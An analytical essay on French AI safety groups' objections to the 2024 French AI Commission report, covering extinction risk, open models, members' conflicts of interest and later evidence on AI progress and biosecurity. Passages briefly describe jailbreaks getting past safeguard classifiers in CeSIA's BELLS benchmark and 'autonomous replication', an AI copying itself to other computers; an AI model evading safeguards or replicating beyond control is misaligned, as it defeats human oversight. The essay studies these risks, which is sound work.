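# French AI safety advocates' critique of the 2024 French AI Commission report

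## The commission's report and its case on catastrophic risk

In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a panel of fifteen experts appointed by the government six months earlier, published *AI: Our Ambition for France* (*IA : notre ambition pour la France*). The Commission urged France to spend heavily on AI and treated the idea that AI might wipe out humanity as a hypothesis that should not drive policy. French advocates of AI safety, the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it, objected that the Commission had dismissed the danger without giving an argument. They included the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, and Pause IA, a campaign group.

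The terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" recur in the dispute. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. An engineered epidemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but probably not existential. Someone can take catastrophic risk seriously and still doubt existential risk.

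### The Commission and the two open texts of 2023

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne launched the Commission on 19 September 2023 as a committee on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or code. According to *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), from the prime minister's office, the Hôtel de Matignon, the members had six months to propose concrete ways to adapt the national AI strategy to put France at the forefront of the technology. The office named ethics, productivity, work and sovereignty among the questions AI raised and wanted rules suited to each sector to guard against abuses, but it did not mention extreme risks.

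| Member | Post in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist of innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board of the École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President of the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital policy |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer at the retailer Decathlon; co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group |
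| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive of the software company Dassault Systèmes |
| Luc Julia | Specialist in generative AI |
| Yann Le Cun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder of Mistral, a French developer of AI models |
| Cédric O | Consultant; former secretary of state for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of the Paris AI research institute PRAIRIE |
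| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary at the trade union CFDT Cadres |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder of the Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

Varoquaux, in *AI*, a set of slides about the Commission's work, counts eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society among the members. Critics later objected to the members' ties to AI companies. Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the Commission, which heard some 600 experts and interested parties, and about 7,000 people answered an online consultation. The members gave the report their "general approval", and the Commission describes it as a majority consensus, so individual sentences don't necessarily reflect every member's view.

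Extreme risk was already a public question when they started. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, had published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) ("the pause letter"). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors; failing that, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for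 harm and public money for safety research.

The second text, the "extinction statement", is a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released it on 30 May 2023 with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta, Le Cun's employer, had signed. According to the press release, the concern is with "advanced, future AI systems". The statement specifies no mechanism, probability, date or particular policy.

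### What the Commission wanted France to do

The Commission delivered its report to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. Its 25 recommendations would cost about €5 billion a year for five years, or 0.3% of public spending. The money would go to computing power, chips, training, public services and an investment fund for AI companies. In return, the Commission expected AI to raise annual output by €250 to €420 billion after ten years.

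Technological and industrial investment receives 45% of the total, and governance receives 1%. The costing table divides that 1% into €300 million over five years for diplomacy on global AI governance, €15 million for the evaluation of AI systems and €5 million for national governance. A European chip industry receives €7.7 billion, roughly 500 times the evaluation budget. Spending is a crude measure of importance, since a chip factory is expensive and a team of testers is not, but the Commission's ranking of priorities is similar. *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), from Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI, lists the seven priorities that the Commission put first. Global governance is last of the seven, and evaluation is not among them.

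### "Should we be afraid of AI?"

In section 1.2, a three-page section of the report, the Commission considers whether AI could cause human extinction. It concludes that "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity", but calls for vigilance. The summary at the front of the report is blunter and contrasts this conclusion with "the horror scenarios put forward by some".

The Commission's reasoning starts from the extinction statement, which it paraphrases correctly but attributes in a footnote to the pause letter. It says that discussion of AI often focuses on the most extreme risks, and that this affects how people see the technology. It cites 2023 polls in which 77% of French respondents called AI a real revolution and 68% wanted a pause in its development. Support for a pause was higher in China (79%) and the United States (74%).

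The Commission then turns to history, arguing that every technology that changed daily life frightened people at first, and that some of the fears were imaginary while others were "very real". Trains did not blind their passengers by going too fast, as some had feared, but railways did cause serious accidents, and public authorities had to respond. Electricity made people fear electrocution in the street. The Commission infers that alarm alone is poor evidence of danger, that someone has to sort the fears one by one, and that the response should be proportionate and preserve the benefits. It does not infer that AI is harmless because trains turned out fine. It adds that there will be no "one AI" but many tools with AI in them. A tool that helps a doctor calls for different precautions from one that places advertisements.

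So the Commission sorts the risks, into three classes.

- *Risks of imperfection* come from systems that make mistakes or behave badly without anyone intending it. Examples are false answers, discrimination and leaks of private data. The members expect technical progress to remove some of these and others to persist, especially where the training data are biased or false. In health care and policing they want careful evaluation and supervision.
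- *Risks of malicious use* include cybercrime, disinformation, mass surveillance and biological weapons. The Commission sees no sign that AI will permanently tip the balance towards cybercriminals, provided defenders adopt the same tools. On biological, chemical and physical weapons it finds that generative AI makes production no easier than an online search does, and cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.
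- *Systemic risks* affect society as a whole "and even" humanity as a whole. The Commission puts the disruption of work here, along with the concentration of advanced AI in a few countries, companies and hands. Its chart of risks also has entries for "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior", presumably meaning dangerous conduct that nobody designed into a system. The section explains neither.

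The report discusses extinction at the end of the third class. The members write that no AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity's existence. They say such prospects are "still hypothetical and may never materialize", and so "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI", but do "call for vigilance". They therefore argue that France needs the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems, to anticipate new risks, and the governance to respond to them.

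The commission's policy argument is roughly that no AI system of early 2024 could end humanity, and nobody knows whether a later one could. Meanwhile, AI is already harming people in other ways. A government with limited money and attention should therefore deal with those harms, avoid building its strategy on a scenario that may never happen, and fund instruments that would warn it if the scenario were becoming real. One can accept this argument without believing that the risk is zero. It supports watching and waiting, which is reasonable if the warning comes early enough to act on and somebody builds the instruments.

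### Gradual superiority

The first of those conditions rests on a forecast in section 1.12, where the Commission asks whether to prepare for an AI smarter than people, and this time answers yes. It foresees models that reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world, and assistants that by the end of the decade support people "continuously and in every task". It expects machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, but thinks it very likely that AI systems will improve little by little and that their superiority "will not be sudden".

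If progress is gradual, as the Commission forecasts, dangerous abilities should show up in weak forms first, and a state that tests advanced systems has time to adjust, much as governments learned to make railways safer after accidents. If progress comes in leaps, watching and waiting is much riskier. Yet the Commission gives little support for its forecast. The closest it comes is a passage on robots, which the members expect to spread slowly because the physical world is complicated and societies are slow to change. They cite the self-driving car, which has been repeatedly postponed. Varoquaux makes a related point in his slides, where he describes AI as "a gradual evolution in technology" and a long-term revolution in everyday life, and says the productivity gains of past industrial revolutions took twenty years to appear. Both arguments are mainly evidence about how fast people adopt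 a technology, and much weaker evidence about how fast the systems themselves improve in a laboratory.

The section also describes a dark future in which information bubbles weaken democracy, more competent machines replace workers, and a few companies hold the most advanced technology and absorb most of the value. In each case, the harm comes from what people and firms do with AI or fail to do about it. The scenario does not include an AI system that its operators can no longer control.

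### Why the Commission favoured open models

An open model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Safety advocates tend to worry about open models because developers cannot recall a released model and users can remove its safeguards. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission admits that open access to ever more powerful models "can be a cause for concern", but it favours open models in section 1.9 of its report.

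The Commission assesses open models by asking how much danger they add to what already exists. Closed models also carry risk, since people can get around some of their safeguards. For biological and cyber risks, the Commission finds no evidence that open models are worse than closed ones, and it repeats that a model helps with a biological weapon no more than a search engine would. It concedes that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But it argues that models with these abilities already circulate widely on the internet and that restricting new ones "will therefore not reduce the risk". Overall, the Commission sees no "significant additional risk compared with closed models" and would focus on countermeasures such as cybersecurity.

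The Commission weighs the risks of open models against several benefits. Outsiders can inspect an open model and help to secure it. Companies can adapt it to their own needs without training one from scratch, which also saves energy. New firms can enter a market that American companies already dominate. This last benefit matters a good deal to the Commission because it counts the concentration of power among the systemic risks, which makes openness part of its safety policy as well as its industrial policy.

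The comparison is sensible for the models of early 2024. It does not settle what to do about a future open model that is the first to offer some dangerous ability, because nothing equivalent would be circulating yet. The Commission would presumably answer with third-party evaluation, which its recommendation on open AI calls for, but it budgets nothing for that recommendation in its costing table.

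### Standards, evaluation and no "AI Safety Office"

The Commission counted at least fifty initiatives on AI governance and found them scattered and without binding force. Its most ambitious safety proposal was to replace them with a World AI Organization, founded by treaty, which would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The organisation would also assess the state of knowledge on AI and its effects, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and representatives of research, companies, public-interest organisations and territories would hold the rest. To keep standard-setting independent of interested parties, the Commission suggested giving the task to a specialised body with a high degree of autonomy. It hoped to lay the foundations for the organisation at the AI summit that France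 hosted in Paris in February 2025.

The Commission was hardly complacent in calling for binding world standards, which go further than anything in the extinction statement. But its reasons differed from the statement's. It noted that "discourses based on existential risks" had prevailed at the British summit of November 2023, and it recommended the French position, which recognised the risks but also stressed the benefits, as a basis for international agreement.

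Within France, the Commission wanted a network of public and private evaluators. The EU's AI Act, which was close to adoption, requires checks on "high-risk" systems before they go on sale, and each country has to name authorities to enforce it. The members advised against one authority for everything, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'". They reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology, so every sector's regulator has to learn to handle it, and that one central office would slow that learning and make the French system less resilient. By this reasoning, the people who already certify medical equipment should also judge X-ray machines that use AI, with shared technical resources to draw on.

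Such a network works well for X-ray machines, but it is less obvious who in it would examine a general model that belongs to no sector. That question bears on the second condition of watching and waiting. In section 1.2, the commission promises the capacity to evaluate "the most advanced AI systems" and anticipate new risks. But the chapter on evaluation mostly covers false answers, sexist results, leaks of confidential data, reliability in medicine, and bias in recruitment. The members recommend research on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and concede that nobody agrees yet on what makes it effective. They do not list the dangerous abilities that testers should look for, or say what France should do if a test found one.

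### The fear of decline

The Commission's alarm is about France and Europe falling behind. Americans invest 20 times as much in AI as the French do, or three to four times as much relative to wealth. Between 2001 and 2022, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France, and the members attribute part of the gap to France largely missing the digital revolution. They warn that if France falls behind in AI, foreign suppliers would take a growing share of its wealth, and their models would carry foreign cultural references into French schools and offices. The Commission's summary uses the phrase "losing control of our future", which could have come from the pause letter, to describe a country that fails to master AI while the United States and China do.

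The members cite China as a historical warning. In the middle of the 17th century, its output per head was only 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France. According to the Commission, its rulers then closed the country to trade and new techniques, and it missed the industrial revolutions. Two centuries later, its output per head was five times lower than Europe's. By 1900 it was ten times lower, and foreign powers had imposed unequal treaties. The lesson is that abstaining from a technological revolution is itself dangerous, which is a serious argument against one country holding back alone. But the signatories of the pause letter had asked for a pause that would bind all the leading laboratories at once, and China's example has little bearing on that proposal.

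The co-chairs made the same case to parliament on 26 March 2024. OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology, published the exchange as *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). Bouverot said that AI, like any technology, carries risks, particularly "societal and environmental" ones, and that France had noticed the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake. She called the Commission's attitude a "reasoned optimism". Aghion defended the €5 billion a year as an investment in growth that would later repay the public debt. He warned that if France did nothing, it would have no AI companies of its own and its existing firms would lose ground. Countries that had stayed out of past technological revolutions, he said, had ended up poorer and dominated by others.

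Senators asked about deepfakes, fraud, jobs, water and energy, and whether AI might erode human intelligence. On deepfakes, Bouverot pointed to watermarks, the law and public education. She also regretted that the Commission had not been able to cover the environment better. Aghion mentioned in passing that AI can improve itself, and presented this as a reason to expect faster research and growth. AI safety researchers usually count it among their worries. In an hour and a half, neither the co-chairs nor any of the parliamentarians brought up extinction or the loss of control over AI systems. Near the end, Aghion called for a national union around AI like the one for defence, and spoke of a "great risk" that France would miss out on AI.

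## What the critics objected to, checked against the report

The main criticisms of the Commission are in three texts: a note by CeSIA, a post on the web forum LessWrong, and a much longer counter-report by Pause IA. The writers belonged to the same small community but wrote separately, and CeSIA is not responsible for Pause IA's claims.

### The critics and their texts

CeSIA, led by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, was founded in March 2024, the month the Commission published its report. It grew out of EffiSciences, an association that promotes socially useful research and the reduction of catastrophic risks. Its founders first ran ML4Good, a series of ten-day courses on technical AI safety. They also teach an accredited AI safety course at the École normale supérieure, whose board Anne Bouverot chaired. In the run-up to the Paris summit of February 2025, CeSIA had eight employees and was teaching,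 doing technical research and advising public bodies. When its staff present the risks of AI, they prefer to cite demonstrated failures and generally leave out theory such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. This is probably sensible with a government that regards extinction as hypothetical.

CeSIA responded to the Commission in a 2024 note, *Pour une IA française tournée vers l'avenir* ("For a French AI that looks to the future"). According to Pause IA's counter-report, CeSIA never received a reply. The Commission's mandate ended with its report, so it may no longer have been anyone's job to reply.

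The LessWrong post *Introduction to French AI Policy* (2024) came out around the French parliamentary elections that summer. Its author appears to be Lucie Philippon, since commenters use the name Lucie and CeSIA lists a Lucie Philippon among its collaborators. The author wrote it for a course on AI governance, to explain to foreigners why the French government "seemed dismissive of potential AI risks". The author had worked with that government on AI governance since January 2024, and claimed to be confident in the facts but less so in the interpretations. Most of the post is a guide to French companies, think tanks and officials. A few paragraphs discuss the Commission's report, stating objections with little supporting argument.

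Pause IA, the French branch of an international campaign to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems, wrote the counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: Our Fears for France"), whose title plays on that of the Commission's report. Maxime Fournes led the work on the 96-page document, which took volunteers about 400 hours. Fourteen experts reviewed it. They could endorse individual sections but did not endorse the recommendations, so their endorsements do not show whether they share Pause IA's aims.

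Philippon estimated that the whole French AI safety community was about 20 people. One of the first commenters under the post was a young Pause IA activist, who said the group was writing a reply to the Commission and credited Philippon for their discovery of PauseAI. Because the critics are connected, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. But most of their objections are about what the Commission wrote, which anyone can check against the report.

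### "Horror scenarios" and a wrong footnote

Critics accused the French Artificial Intelligence Commission of ridiculing people who warn about extinction. The evidence is mostly in two phrases. The Commission titled its first chapter "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and in the executive summary it contrasts its own view with "horror scenarios put forward by some". Both phrases imply, before any argument, that the fear is excessive. But the Commission also warns against excessive hope, and writes in the same summary that it expects neither mass unemployment nor "an automatic acceleration of growth". In section 1.2, it discusses extinction at some length without mocking anyone, and ends by calling for vigilance. "Ridicule" is a fair word for one phrase in the summary but too strong for the rest, although many more people will have read the summary than section 1.2.

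Philippon goes further, writing that the Commission "dismisses most risks from AI" and that it compares the fear of AI with overblown fears of electricity and trains. This is half right at best. The Commission used the railways as an example of both real and imaginary dangers, and it accepted a fairly long list of harms from AI. It set aside a narrower set of risks, extinction and the loss of human control over AI systems.

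The critics also caught a clear mistake in section 1.2, where the Commission paraphrases the extinction statement, gives it 60 signatories, and cites the pause letter in the footnote. Hundreds of people had signed the extinction statement and tens of thousands had signed the pause letter, so the number is wrong for both. The statement warns about extinction, while the letter calls for a six-month pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement and went on training larger models.

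The Commission got the content of the extinction statement right, and correcting the footnote would not undermine its argument. But the error suggests that nobody who checked the section knew the two texts well, even though they were the two best-known documents in the debate.

Correcting the footnote would not fix a bigger problem. The Commission concludes that *today's* AI will not end humanity and presents this as a rebuttal, but neither group of signatories had claimed otherwise. Both were worried about later systems. To disagree with either text, the Commission needed to argue that later systems would also be safe, or that people would have time to make them safe. It comes closest with its forecast of gradual progress, which appears more than thirty pages later and is never connected to the warnings.

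### Did the Commission look ahead?

Philippon objected that the Commission was "not anticipating future development" and treated AI's current abilities "as a fixed point". This is wrong as a description of the whole report. In section 1.12, the members expect machines to overtake people in more and more areas. In the executive summary, they ask for "ongoing and ambitious forward-looking work" on AI so that France can anticipate its effects on society.

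The objection is much stronger given that the members don't seem to have used their forecast. The clearest example is their estimate of growth. The Commission calculates that automating certain tasks could double France's annual growth, but it describes this gain as temporary because "no further productivity gains could be expected" once the whole economy has adopted AI.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that AI can do a fixed set of tasks. In that case, output rises as companies adopt AI one after another, and growth returns to normal when the last of them has finished. But if AI keeps learning to do new tasks, as predicted in section 1.12, there is no last company, because the early adopters will have more work to automate by the time the late ones catch up. The estimate covers roughly the years to 2034, and the Commission expects assistants that help people in every task by 2030.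 The two forecasts therefore cover overlapping years but describe different technologies.

The members, however, treat the effect of AI on innovation separately from the effect of automation. They say that if AI speeds up the discovery of new proteins, materials and products, it could permanently raise the growth rate, though they call this effect uncertain. Philippon's "fixed point" therefore describes the calculation behind the headline number well, but not what the members believed might happen.

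The forecast is missing from the analysis of jobs too. The Commission writes that AI "will not replace humans" in the coming years, that most workers will gain from the automation of boring and gruelling tasks, and that the overall effect on employment should be favourable. It expects new professions to make up for the old ones. This happened with earlier technologies because people remained better than machines at the new work. In section 1.12 the members imagine a future in which more competent machines replace workers, but they don't consider what that would do to the employment forecast.

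The Commission also judged open models mostly by what existing models could do. CeSIA's worries about France's support for open models concern later risks, including misuse of *future* systems by many scattered people, weaker means of control, and "autonomous replication", in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. Comparing the chatbots of early 2024 with an internet search is not relevant to any of these risks. It is reasonable to answer that a government should not restrict a useful technology today because of abilities it may have later, but that position requires a way of noticing when those abilities have arrived.

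### Safety research and cyber attacks

Critics also complained that the Commission ignored research on AI safety. It did not ignore all of it, since it recommends more red teaming, which is a form of safety research. Its World AI Organization was also meant to track research on AI.

The Commission does not include safety research among its priorities. The executive summary has six main lines of action: training the nation, directing savings towards innovation, computing power, access to data, public research, and global governance. Safety research would have fit most naturally under public research, where the Commission proposes to free researchers from administrative constraints, pay them better and double the public resources for AI research. It does not reserve any of the increase for work on safety, though French laboratories doing such work could presumably have applied for the money.

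The omission matters because the Commission's plan relies on tests and safeguards, and nobody in 2024 knew how to make these reliable. CeSIA's main technical project, a benchmark called BELLS that it published after the Commission had reported, shows the difficulty. BELLS tests the separate safeguard programs that many companies use to monitor an AI model's inputs and outputs and catch attacks, but not the model itself. One test used several collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules. Every safeguard detected fewer than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one collection. The safeguards often failed in situations that their developers had not foreseen during training.

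CeSIA concluded that evaluations and safeguards "are not ready yet". This finding concerns the products available in 2024, and a jailbreak that gets past a filter is far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a country can evaluate advanced AI well as soon as it decides to. The Commission's tiny budget for evaluation could have given the critics a stronger argument than the missing pages on theory.

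Critics also pointed out that cyber risk gets only a few sentences, which is true of the report's discussion of risks. In its summary, the Commission names cyber attacks and disinformation as malicious acts that AI makes easier, but does not elaborate. The members may have thought the point obvious. But their reassurance in section 1.2 that defenders can use the same tools holds only if hospitals, town halls and small companies adopt AI for defence about as fast as criminals adopt it for attack. Elsewhere in the summary, the members complain that French companies adopt AI more slowly than American or British ones, but they do not connect this to the risk that defenders will fall behind attackers. None of the six lines of action is about cyber defence.

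### The members' interests

The critics named four members with ties to companies that had a stake in the outcome.

- Yann Le Cun's employer, Meta, releases open models. Philippon calls him "a notable skeptic of catastrophic risks".
- Arthur Mensch is a sceptic as well. His company, Mistral, trains both open and closed models and had lobbied to remove the rules on general-purpose systems from the EU's AI Act.
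- Cédric O had invested in Mistral and had worked to loosen the same rules.
- Joëlle Barral worked at Google.

The founder of a French company that trains AI models sat on the Commission, which recommended three measures that would benefit such a company: a €10 billion investment fund for French AI, a tax credit for training models, and public guarantees that new computing centres would have customers. This is a financial conflict of interest, as it would be in any industry, whatever the merits of the recommendations.

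The link between the members' interests and their view of extinction is weaker. Companies that fear regulation have a motive to play down dangers that might prompt it, and this may help explain the Commission's favourable view of open models. But the Commission also called for binding world standards on AI systems, the kind of rule Mistral had been lobbying against in Brussels, and devoted another section to preventing market dominance, which Google would not have asked for. If commercial interest determined views on extinction, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should have been sceptics too, since they had as much to lose from regulation as Mensch did. Instead, they signed the extinction statement. Some critics of those companies see a commercial motive in the signatures too, which shows how easily one can find a motive for either opinion.

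The conflict-of-interest charge also cannot show that the Commission was wrong. Experiments can test whether a chatbot helps somebody make a biological weapon, and the answer doesn't depend on who employs Le Cun. Proving that interests changed the text would require drafts, minutes or a member's account of the discussions. The Commission published only a majority consensus, so readers can't tell which members held which positions.

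The critics' other point about the membership, that none of the fifteen was an expert in AI safety, seems more useful. Some came fairly close. Nozha Boujemaa co-chaired the OECD's group of AI experts, and Martin Tisné was on the board of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits that works on responsible AI. Neither worked on loss of control over AI systems. Philippon describes Bouverot as worried mainly about bias, discrimination and concentrated power, which is close to the list of risks the Commission took most seriously. A specialist on the panel would probably have corrected the footnote quickly, and might have asked why section 1.12 had no effect on section 1.2. But a specialist might not have changed the conclusion, since Le Cun knew a great deal about AI and was not persuaded.

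The critics also had financial and industry ties. CeSIA's funders include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work to reduce catastrophic risks, so its staff are paid to work on a problem that the Commission doubted. Its board included Milo Rignell of LightOn, a French company that develops AI models, and one of its advisers worked at Anthropic. These ties don't make CeSIA's objections wrong, for the reasons given earlier.

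### Had anyone made the case?

At the end of the post, Philippon offers an alternative to the explanation about interests. Philippon thought France lacked prominent people raising the alarm, and wrote that "barely anybody has tried presenting the AI Safety side of the debate." Sceptics of AI risk also have influence in other countries, including Britain, so Philippon argues that their presence in France can't explain why the British government had taken extinction much more seriously.

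The dates fit the theory, since CeSIA did not exist until the month the report came out, and twenty people, some of them students, make a small lobby. CeSIA's reception afterwards also gives the theory some support. Within about its first year, CeSIA held round tables with Mistral, the OECD, the data protection authority CNIL and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. It presented the risks of AI at the headquarters of many of the organisations that took part and advised the government on its new centre for AI evaluation. An expert consultation for the Paris summit cited CeSIA's contribution 11 times in its final report to the organisers. A government hostile to the subject would probably not have given CeSIA access so quickly. However, these are CeSIA's own figures, and they measure access, not whether officials changed anything as a result.

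The Commission's paraphrase of the extinction statement weakens Philippon's explanation, because it shows that the members knew the safety case existed. They rejected its conclusion but may never have seen the reasoning behind it. The one-sentence statement doesn't give that reasoning, and the members don't discuss it in section 1.2.

The comparison with Britain is also weaker than it first seems, because sceptics were more powerful in France than in Britain. Britain's leading AI laboratory was Google DeepMind, whose head had signed the extinction statement. France's was Mistral, and Meta's research laboratory in Paris was under Le Cun. If a French minister had asked the country's most successful AI people whether to worry about extinction, most would have said no. That could have happened without any lobbying, and a few more safety advocates in Paris might not have outweighed it.

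## The main disagreements and the evidence since 2024

In March 2024 the Commission and its critics could both accept that no existing AI system threatened humanity's survival. They still disagreed about policy because the Commission wanted France to plan mainly for AI's existing capabilities, while the critics wanted it to plan for those AI might soon have.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments asked for this research survey at the 2023 British summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and they recommend no particular policy. The senior advisers included Gaël Varoquaux, who had sat on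 the Commission, and the writers included Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society slowly.

Waiting depends on a timely warning, while the weakness of planning around forecasts is that they change. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include Kokotajlo, all expected it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. The Commission could fairly reply that a five-year budget can't rest on a date that shifts by about a year in three months, though the critics could answer that the date had moved closer.

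### The pace of progress

The Commission expected AI to overtake people gradually. The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress since then is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. The horizon measures the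 difficulty of tasks, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the seven-month trend had held, the horizon would have been about seven hours by then.

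The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

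Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so doublings within that range made progress look faster than it was. But above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty, and the growth from one hour to 27 hours is entirely in this range.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.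 Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google collected on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

So far the Commission has been right that progress would be continuous. Successive models have improved fairly smoothly, and weak versions of an ability have usually come before strong ones, though Bengio and colleagues caution that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. But continuous progress can still be very fast, and the Commission didn't allow for that. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a new panel took six months, as the Commission did, the best models' horizon would roughly triple in that time.

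AI may also be shortening the intervals, through the self-improvement that Aghion had mentioned to parliament. In a heavily redacted study of November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Watching and waiting depends on how much time governments have to react, and the evidence on that favours the critics.

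### Biological weapons, cyber attacks and open models

The Commission wrote that generative AI made it no easier to produce biological, chemical or physical weapons than an online search did, citing a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the study, researchers played malicious groups and wrote attack plans. In the main comparison, four of the twelve three-person teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI language models. The teams worked for seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per person. Eight experts in biology and security then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

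The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Some people who worried about AI risk accepted this. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written by someone who had shared earlier claims on the subject and thought it important to publicise the negative result.

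The study was small, and Mouton and colleagues were open about its limits. They tested models from summer 2023, and the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Their statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so they could have missed a modest benefit. One of the models also refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to the internet, so its safeguards may explain part of the result. The other model answered more freely, and its teams did slightly worse. Above all, the researchers studied the planning of a biological attack and left out the laboratory work. The Commission stretched their finding by applying it to *production* and to chemical and physical weapons. It also left out their advice to keep monitoring newer models.

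*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a commentary in *Nature*, described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory experiments. In 2025 several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests did not show that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody knows how far practical obstacles still hold novices back. Still, the companies that knew the models best were no longer willing to give the reassurance that the Commission had given a year or so earlier.

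This change affects the argument about open models more than the Commission's critics seem to have noticed. The Commission saw no significant extra risk in open models compared with closed ones. That was plausible while neither kind could help much with a weapon, because a closed model's safeguards had little to prevent. Once a model might help, its safeguards matter, and users can remove them more easily from an open model. Bengio and colleagues add that people can run an open model where nobody is monitoring. They agree with the Commission about the benefits for research and business, especially for those with fewer resources. So the case for openness still stands for most models, but the claim that open and closed models are equally risky no longer holds for the most capable ones.

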